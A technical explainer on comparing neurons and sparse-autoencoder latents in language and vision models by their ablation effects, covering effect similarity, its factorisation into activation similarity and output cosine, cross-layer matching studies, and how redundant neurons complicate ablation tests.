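Write x for the vector at some layer, hⱼ for the activation of unit j on that vector, and dⱼ for the direction the unit writes. Let F stand for the rest of the model, so that F(x) is the list of next-token scores. Removing unit j changes the scores by

eⱼ = F(x − hⱼdⱼ) − F(x)

Suvorikova and colleagues, who call this measure causal similarity, define the effect similarity of units j and k as

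s(j, k) = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² × E‖eₖ‖²)

where E is the average over the tokens of a text. This is a cosine, like activation similarity, but each unit's row now has an entry for every combination of a token in the text and an item in the vocabulary. The result is 1 if the two removals change all the scores in the same proportions, and −1 if they change them in opposite directions.

The definition treats each token separately. In a transformer, attention also carries a change at one token to later tokens, so a complete test would include the scores at those later tokens too.

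Now suppose that the later layers act linearly, meaning that F(x) = Jx + c for a fixed matrix J and a constant c. Most of the expression for eⱼ cancels, which leaves

eⱼ = −hⱼ Jdⱼ

The vector Jdⱼ is the unit's direction as the output "sees" it, with one number for each score. Substituting this into the definition separates the activations from the directions:

s(j, k) = E[hⱼhₖ] (Jdⱼ · Jdₖ) / (√(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²]) × ‖Jdⱼ‖ ‖Jdₖ‖)

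= ρ(j, k) × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

Here ρ is the activation similarity, calculated without subtracting averages. Effect similarity is therefore activation similarity times the output cosine, which is the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output.

Neurons A and C in the six-token example had an activation similarity of 0.72. Suppose A's direction raises the score of "Obama" by 2 per unit of activation, while C's raises the scores of "Obama" and "president" by 1 each. The output cosine is 2 / (2 × √2) = 0.71, so the effect similarity is 0.72 × 0.71 = 0.51.

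If the later layers are linear, the activation similarity of two units limits how similar their effects can be. For example, two units with an activation similarity of 0.6 can't have an effect similarity above 0.6, because the cosine between their directions can't exceed 1. But even units with an activation similarity of 1 can have any effect similarity from −1 to 1, depending on their directions.

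The formula also resolves two difficulties with correlations. First, reversing the signs of both a gated neuron's activation and its output direction leaves its effect unchanged. The activation similarity and output cosine with the original are then both −1, so the effect similarity is correctly 1. Second, if a researcher sets units to their average activation instead of zero, ρ is computed from activations with their averages subtracted, which makes it the Pearson correlation. The absolute value of the Pearson correlation between two neurons therefore limits how similar their effects can be when each is set to its average.

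### Why neither firing nor direction is enough

Searching by decoder cosine can give completely different partners than searching by activation similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two constructions in which a pair of latents reconstructs every vector exactly.

In one example, every vector is z × g, where g is a fixed direction and z is a positive number that varies from token to token. Both latents write g, so their decoder cosine is 1. One fires with activation z when z is at most 2, and the other fires with activation z when z is above 2. They never fire on the same token, so their activation similarity is 0.

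In the other construction, every vector is z × (g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. Both latents have activation z on every token, but one writes g₁ and the other writes g₂, so their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder cosine is 0.

The proof shows that such pairs can exist, but they may not be common. A sparsity penalty would discourage the construction with perpendicular directions, because a single latent could write the combined direction with an activation of √2 z, while the pair's activations total 2z.

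The two similarities together still don't determine the effect, because the later layers can change the angle between two directions. Suppose the scores depend only on the sum of two coordinates of the vector. A latent that writes to one coordinate and a latent that writes to the other have a decoder cosine of 0 but identical effects whenever they fire together. Or suppose two latents write (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the later layers ignore the first coordinate. Their decoder cosine is 0.98, which passes every cutoff used for matching, but their output cosine is −1, so when they fire together, one raises the scores that the other lowers.

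### When the later layers aren't linear

Real later layers contain nonlinear functions, so J changes with the input. The cap is then a weighted activation similarity, which gives more weight to tokens where the output responds strongly to the two directions. The weighted similarity can be higher than the ordinary one, so the ordinary one is a strict cap only if J is constant. For example, if the later layers responded to neurons A and C only on token 3, where both have an activation of 4, the weighted similarity would be 1 instead of 0.72.

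Removing a unit can also move the vector so far that no single J describes the change. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the resulting error. If Eⱼ is the typical size of unit j's real effect and Rⱼ is a limit on the part of it that the linear approximation misses, then

|real effect similarity − linear effect similarity| ≤ 2Rⱼ/Eⱼ + 2Rₖ/Eₖ

If the missed part is at most 5% of each effect, for example, the two similarities differ by at most 0.2. The limit is

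Rⱼ = ½ H √E[hⱼ⁴]

where H is the greatest curvature of F anywhere between the original vector and the vector after removal. The fourth power means that a few very strong activations can make the bound useless. Checking the curvature only at the starting point isn't enough either. The function F(z) = z + 10z³ has a slope of 1 and no curvature at 0, so the linear approximation predicts that moving from 0 to −1 changes the output by −1. The real change is −11.

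One can usually calculate the linear version more cheaply than the real one, but these limits mean that it can't replace ablation.

### Units in different layers

Suvorikova and colleagues assume that both SAEs describe the same place in the model. The following version for two layers uses the same steps but isn't in their paper.

Let u be a unit in an earlier layer and v a unit in a later one. Each layer has its own map to the output, J₁ for the earlier layer and J₂ for the later one. If both maps are linear, the effects of removal are −hᵤ J₁dᵤ and −hᵥ J₂dᵥ, so

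s(u, v) = ρ(u, v) × cos(J₁dᵤ, J₂dᵥ)

Activation similarity caps effect similarity as before. What changes is the meaning of the decoder cosine. Within one layer, two units with identical directions have an output cosine of 1. In different layers they may not, because the layers in between can respond to the earlier unit's output and add something of their own:

J₁dᵤ = J₂dᵤ + J₂Mdᵤ

Here M describes what the layers in between add to the residual stream in response to a change in it. Suppose u, in the earlier layer, and v, in the later layer, write the same direction, and this direction raises "Obama" by 2 at the later layer. If the layers in between also respond to u by raising "president" by 2, the total effect on ("Obama", "president") is (2, 2) for u and (2, 0) for v. Their output cosine is only 0.71, although their decoder cosine is 1.

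The term with M can also make two units' effects agree when the units aren't duplicates. Suppose neuron v fires only because it reads what u writes, and u affects the output only by activating v. Removing u also silences v, so removing either one changes the output in the same way. Their effect similarity is 1 even though they are successive steps of one computation.

A researcher can distinguish these cases by removing u while holding v at its original activation. If the effect disappears, u was working through v, but if it stays the same, u affects the output without going through v. Gurnee and colleagues used a related technique called path ablation, which deletes a neuron's contribution from the input of one component and leaves it in place everywhere else. They used it to find a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium that partly switches off an attention head in layer 5. When the neuron fires,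 the head attends more to the marker at the beginning of the text, which carries little information. Deleting the neuron's positive activations from the head's input reduced this attention and made the head's output larger.

For latents, the more common complication is that the residual stream can carry a direction forward unchanged. Suppose one latent represents that direction after layer 5 and its match represents it after layer 6. Removing either latent subtracts nearly the same vector, so the two effects differ mainly because of what layer 6 does with the direction. High effect similarity is therefore expected for such a pair and is weak evidence that the model does the same work twice.

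### Neurons that promote or suppress the same tokens

In the last few layers, researchers can estimate a neuron's effect from its weights. The model calculates its next-token scores with a fixed matrix called the unembedding, so multiplying this matrix by a neuron's output direction gives roughly how much the neuron raises or lowers each score. The estimate ignores the neuron's effects through later layers, so it is most reliable near the end of the model.

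When Gurnee and colleagues did this for GPT-2 medium, they found three common patterns. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leave most others nearly unchanged. Suppression neurons lower the scores of a related set, such as all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons raise the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest, for example separating tokens that begin with a space from tokens that don't. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of these types.

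The skew and kurtosis of a neuron's effects over the vocabulary distinguish the types. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. From about the middle of the model, prediction neurons become steadily more common until the last layers, where suppression neurons are more common. All five seeds of GPT-2 medium had this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters largely did too.

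Comparing activations alone can confuse the two types, because suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers the scores of years tends to fire just before a year, which is also when a neuron that raises them would be useful. If two such neurons had an activation similarity of 0.8 and an output cosine of −0.9, their effect similarity would be −0.72, but a search by activation would list them as close counterparts. This error would be most likely when comparing neurons across layers, since suppression neurons usually come later.

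Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may combine many prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens to make a more reliable estimate. In that sense, the neurons contribute to one task. But if a researcher removed both types to stop the model from writing years, removing the suppression neurons would partly offset the effect of removing the prediction neurons.

They also examined two neurons, one in each of the last two layers, whose output directions are nearly opposite (cosine −0.886). The neuron in the last layer has a large output direction but hardly any direct effect on the relative scores. It works through the normalization step that rescales the vector just before the unembedding, so looking at the unembedding alone would miss its effect. Fixing the neuron's activation at higher values made the normalization shrink the rest of the vector, which brought the scores closer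 together and made the model less certain of the next token. Fixing the other neuron's activation at higher values made the model more certain.

Researchers intervened on two related neurons in different layers of a language model and found that they had opposite effects, as expected from their directions. A similarity search that used the absolute value of the cosine would have treated them as near-duplicates. However, the researchers chose this pair for its unusual weights, not for similar firing. They also found cases in which raising the last-layer neuron's activation made the model more certain, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

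### Reading a latent's effect from its weights

The same approach works for latents. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each latent's decoder direction with the unembedding to estimate which next tokens the latent promotes. They also compared its encoder direction with the embeddings of the input tokens to estimate which input tokens activate it.

The researchers called a latent semantic if its ten strongest tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. One such latent in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "your" and its equivalents in several languages. On average, about a quarter of the latents in a layer of the model met this definition for output tokens. The exact share depends on thresholds that the researchers set by inspecting examples.

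To check these estimates, they tested 100 semantic latents per layer in several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on the prompt that most activated each latent, removed the latent's contribution and measured the change in the score of its strongest token. For comparison, they removed a latent of matched size that fired at the same position but didn't meet the definition. Removing the semantic latent changed the score more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latent.

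So two latents that fire at the same position can have very different effects on a given token. The large gap is less surprising given that the experiment measured only the token that the semantic latent promotes most. The comparison latent may have had a large effect on other tokens. The latents were also chosen because they both fired at one position in one prompt, so they weren't matched by activation over a longer text.

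Other latents mainly affect where the next layer's attention heads attend. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the heads' weights to find latents that should concentrate a token's attention on a few targets or attract attention from other tokens. Removing a latent of the first type changed attention at its own position 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison latent did (the range of median ratios across experiments). For latents that attract attention, the range was 9 to 37 times. Comparing only the tokens that two latents promote would miss these effects.

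Latents at different depths can also share a description but do different work. In Llama 3.1 8B, latents that align with input tokens are common in the early layers and nearly absent after the first third of the model. Those that align with output tokens are almost absent in the earliest layers but make up over half of the latents in the last layer. An early latent and a late one could both have the description "freezer", even though the early one activates on the word in the text and the late one predicts that it will come next.

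In Gemma 2, by contrast, both kinds of alignment are most common in the first and last layers, probably because Gemma uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama uses separate matrices. A researcher can therefore compare latents' token effects more easily than their full effects, but should compare the input and output sides separately.

### Replacing latents with their matches in other layers

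If two latents do the same work, one should be able to replace the other. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, tested this between layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Their method uses transport between the contexts of two individual latents, whereas the transport plan of Suvorikova and colleagues moves mass between the latents of two SAEs.

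The method takes the tokens on which each latent is most active and weights them by activation, with each latent's weights summing to 1. It then picks one of the two layers and represents every token by the model's vector at that layer, so both latents' contexts are in the same space even if the latents come from different layers. The distance between the latents is the least total movement needed to turn one set of weights into the other.

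For example, suppose latent X has weights of 0.75 on "surgeon" and 0.25 on "nurse", and latent Y has weights of 0.5 on "physician" and 0.5 on "midwife". The costs of moving a full unit of weight are:

| | "physician" | "midwife" |
|---|---|---|
| "surgeon" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "nurse" | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The optimal plan moves 0.5 from "surgeon" to "physician", 0.25 from "surgeon" to "midwife" and 0.25 from "nurse" to "midwife". The distance is 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.175. X and Y can therefore be close without sharing any tokens, and comparing token lists would miss this. Each latent's match is the nearest latent in the other layer, and several latents can have the same match.

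Cao and colleagues evaluated the matches in two ways. First, a language model described both latents in each pair from the tokens that activate them and judged whether the descriptions were similar. Second, they replaced the original latents with their matches in an SAE's reconstruction, substituted that reconstruction for the model's own vector, and measured the loss. The table compares their method with matching by decoder cosine.

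| Model and layers | Judged similar, contexts | Judged similar, decoder cosine | Loss, contexts | Loss, decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 3.775 | 3.774 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 3.806 | 3.810 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 3.828 | 3.855 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 2.74784 | 2.74774 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 2.74809 | 2.74813 |
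| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% | 2.74866 | 2.74884 |

The judge preferred the new method's matches throughout, by a large margin in Gemma. The margin may be smaller in GPT-2 partly because its SAEs describe the residual stream, which carries directions from layer to layer and so makes features easier to match by decoder cosine. The Gemma SAEs describe the output of each feed-forward part, which doesn't carry directions between layers.

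The loss barely distinguishes between the methods. In Gemma's layers 12 and 13, one method had nearly three times as many matches judged similar as another, but its loss was slightly worse. Across all the methods and layers tested in Gemma, the loss varied by only about 0.001. In GPT-2, matching layer 0 to layer 11 through a chain of decoder cosines gave a loss of 3.831, with 5.4% of matches judged similar. The new method gave nearly the same loss, 3.828, with 17.2% judged similar.

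The losses can't support Cao and colleagues' interpretation that their matches have similar functional roles, because the loss stays nearly the same for good and bad matches. The replaced latents may have little influence on the output, or the rest of the model may compensate for errors. Comparisons with random replacements and with deleting the same latents would show how much the loss could have changed. Comparing the effects of individual latents would also help, because the total loss can hide large changes in opposite directions.

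They ran another test on latents involved in adding two single digits, all from layer 19 of Gemma. Each latent's activations on the 100 possible pairs of digits form a grid, which shows what the latent responds to, such as a first number of 5. Volunteers who didn't know which method had produced each match rated the new method's matches substantially higher. The grids show what the latents detect more precisely than written descriptions do, but the test still compares activations.

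### Removing matched latents from vision encoders

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026), who wasn't involved in the 2015 study of image filters, compared the effects of matched latents pair by pair. The latents in each pair come from SAEs trained from different seeds on the same layer of the same vision encoder. Vision encoders turn an image into one vector for each small patch, so the results don't apply directly to language models.

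Li used two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, each with 12 layers. The three main settings had five SAEs each. From each SAE, he sampled 128 latents and found their partners in the other four by one-to-one matching on decoder cosine, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. He then removed one latent of each pair, recorded the change in the encoder's output over 500 images, and did the same for its partner.

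If e₁ is the change from removing the original latent and e₂ the change from removing its match, the output error is

ε = Σ‖e₂ − e₁‖² / Σ‖e₁‖²

summed over the images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the original effect. Unlike effect similarity, the output error depends on size. If the match has an effect in the same direction but half as large, ε is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes.

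The two measures are closely related. If R is the size of the match's effect divided by the size of the original's, expanding the square gives

ε = 1 + R² − 2Rs

where s is the effect similarity over the whole output. For a given s, the lowest possible error is 1 − s², so no pair can pass with an effect similarity below √0.75, or 0.87. This is a stricter requirement than the correlation of 0.5 or cosine of 0.7 that many matching studies use.

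| Setting | Latents per SAE | Active per token | Pairs that passed | Passed among close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 |

Every pair that passed was a close match, meaning a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions. But in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% of the close matches failed. On 500 new images from a different part of the collection, the number of passing pairs changed only slightly, to 316, 1,045 and 1,783.

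The controls make it unlikely that pairs passed just because removing any latent has much the same effect. Li matched the sampled latents to latents from SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random during training, and none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. He also kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, so that each latent received another latent's partner. None of these 4,608 pairs passed, whereas in the three settings 54, 230 and 356 of the 512 correct matches for the same latents did. He added this shuffled control after seeing the main results. In another control, where the SAEs learned from random data with the same overall statistics as the real vectors, one of 5,120 pairs passed.

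Decoder cosine alone isn't enough to show that two latents do the same work, as a check on altered SAEs illustrates. Li copied each SAE and reassigned the copy's encoder directions and biases to different latents, leaving the decoder directions in place. Each original latent then had a partner in the copy with a decoder cosine of 1 that responded to something else. None of the 640 pairs he tested passed.

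It's hard to say why layer 6 did so much worse. Changes made there pass through six more layers, compared with one for layer 11, so two similar changes have more opportunity to diverge. But layer 6 also had far fewer close matches, and its SAEs used many more latents per token. In an earlier development setting, SAEs with 6,144 latents at layer 11 of DINOv2 had a pass rate of 41%. So both the layer and the width of the SAE seem to matter, and the pass rate in one setting can't be used to estimate the rate in another.

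Few of the failures happen because a feature is split over several latents. To test this, Li also tried replacing each latent with a group of up to eight from the other SAE, and with a weighted sum of all of them. With the weighted sum, 345, 1,104 and 1,852 pairs passed in the three settings, only slightly more than with single matches.

### Predicting the result without running later layers

Ablating every matched pair takes a lot of computation, so Li tested two rules for predicting which pairs would pass. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. He fitted these thresholds on the development setting and then left them unchanged.

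The layer rule compares what the two latents add to the vectors at their own layer. It uses the same error formula as before, but with the latents' contributions in place of their effects on the output. If the decoder directions have length 1, the layer error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity and r is the size of the match's activations divided by the size of the original's. This is the formula for the output error with effect similarity replaced by c × ρ, which is what the factorisation gives if the later layers change nothing. The rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25.

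Suppose that a pair has a decoder cosine of 0.96:

| Activation similarity ρ | Size ratio r | Layer error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 | Pass |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.46 | Fail |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | Fail |

A search by decoder cosine would rate these three pairs equally. With r = 1, a pair passes only if its activation similarity is at least 0.91.

| Setting | Wrong predictions, cosine rule | Wrong predictions, layer rule |
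|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 57 of 2,560 (2.2%) | 34 (1.3%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 66 (2.6%) | 23 (0.9%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 86 (3.4%) | 34 (1.3%) |

These error rates are low partly because many pairs are easy to classify. Only 12% of the pairs in layer 6 passed, so a rule that rejected every pair would have an error rate of just 12%. The cosine rule missed 53 of the 304 pairs that passed there, or 17%. Most of its mistakes were missed matches, which a researcher might prefer to accepting bad ones.

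Li devised the layer rule after scoring the main comparisons, so its advantage on those pairs could come from choosing a rule that suited them. On new images, the layer rule still made fewer errors (42, 27 and 28) than the cosine rule (65, 56 and 81). It also made fewer errors on a new sample of latents from the same SAEs, with 33, 32 and 38 against 58, 63 and 63 for the cosine rule.

One of the layer rule's mistakes persisted on a further 250 images. A pair in layer 11 of DINOv2 had a layer error of 0.178, well within the limit, but an output error of 0.451. The two latents' effects were about the same size, so their effect similarity must have been about 0.79. The latents added similar vectors to the layer, but the remaining difference affected the later computation.

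The layer error also ranked pairs less accurately in layer 6, where its rank correlation with the output error was 0.86, than in layer 11, where it was 0.98 in both settings. This fits the idea that a comparison at the layer itself becomes less reliable when more computation follows, although the settings differed in other ways too.

The layer rule is still useful for choosing which pairs to test in a large collection of latents. In layer 6, comparing the latents' contributions took 0.01 seconds per pair once the encoder had processed the images, while testing their effects on the output took about 1.08 seconds. Researchers who ran the full test only where the two rules disagreed would test 37 to 68 pairs per setting and still accept 13 to 27 wrong predictions.

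The layer rule works because both latents add vectors to the same layer. Latents in different layers add their vectors at different points in the model, and a low layer error doesn't account for what happens between those points. A researcher could still use the rule to discard pairs with very different activations, but would have to test the remaining pairs by ablation.

### When a duplicate compensates

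Ablation can give the wrong answer if the model has a spare. Suppose that neurons P and Q both raise the score of "Obama" after "Barack", and that either one is enough. P also raises "president" slightly, and Q raises "Chicago". Removing them might change the scores like this:

| | "Obama" | "president" | "Chicago" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove P | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Remove Q | −0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Remove both | −3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

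The effect similarity of P and Q on this token is only 0.04, because testing one neuron hardly reveals their shared job while the other is still there. A researcher who tested them separately would conclude that they do different work. If neither had a side effect, both effects would be close to zero and their similarity would depend mostly on noise.

This is a realistic concern for neurons because GPT-2 models contain many near-duplicates, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that redundant routes through a model complicate ablation studies. But duplication doesn't always spoil the comparison. If two neurons each contribute half of a signal and the later layers are linear, removing either one halves the signal, so their effects still match. The problem arises when the remaining neuron compensates for the loss.

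Compensation is also a less serious problem for Li's experiment. Matched latents from two SAEs are alternative descriptions of the same vector, not separate parts of the encoder, so removing one doesn't leave the other in place to take over. If both ablations subtract the same vector from the same layer, the later layers compensate equally, which could make both effects smaller but can't make them differ.

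For neurons, the obvious remedy is to remove both and compare the result with the two separate removals. Suppose that the output is a single score:

| Relationship between the neurons | Remove the earlier one | Remove the later one | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own contribution | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The earlier one works only through the later one | −1 | −1 | −1 |

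Removing each neuron separately can't show whether the two contribute independently or act as successive steps, but removing both together can. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects is evidence of redundancy, while a smaller one suggests that the neurons share a route to the output. The joint effect also needs to be compared with that of pairs of unrelated neurons, because nonlinear layers can keep even unrelated effects from adding up exactly.

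The same procedure can give misleading results for matched latents from different SAEs trained on one layer. Subtracting both contributions removes the same feature twice, which can push the vector past zero in that direction. For latents in successive layers, the researcher has to remove the earlier one, recalculate the later one's activation and subtract only the later one's remaining contribution.

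Removing pairs also isn't enough when there are more than two duplicates. The 105 neurons in GPT-2 medium that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text form 5,460 pairs, and removing any one pair would leave 103 neurons that might compensate. Researchers would have to remove whole groups and compare the damage with the damage from removing equally large groups of neurons with similar activations.

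Automatic grouping could help choose the sets. Cao and colleagues also used their distance measure to sort the latents of a circuit, those involved in a particular prediction, into groups with similar contexts. They tested the groups by giving a language model a group's description and asking it to pick out a latent that belonged to the group. Removing each group and measuring the effect would test whether its latents are redundant.

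Neurons that aren't duplicates can also compensate for a missing neuron. A suppression neuron that lowers the score of the most likely token may lower it less when an earlier prediction neuron is missing, which partly restores the score. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons could help explain earlier reports of this kind of self-repair. Removing every neuron that resembles the prediction neuron would leave the suppression neuron in place, so the measured effect would still be too small. Holding later neurons at their original activations prevents this response, but it also blocks any effect the prediction neuron normally has through them, so it measures only the direct effect.

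Larger removals can also push the residual stream outside the range that later layers normally receive, and the damage may have little to do with what the neurons usually do. Setting each neuron to its average activation, as Liu, Wang and Li did for rare-word neurons, keeps the stream closer to normal. But if a neuron is nearly always silent, its average is close to zero, so on the few tokens where it matters, this is almost the same as setting it to zero.
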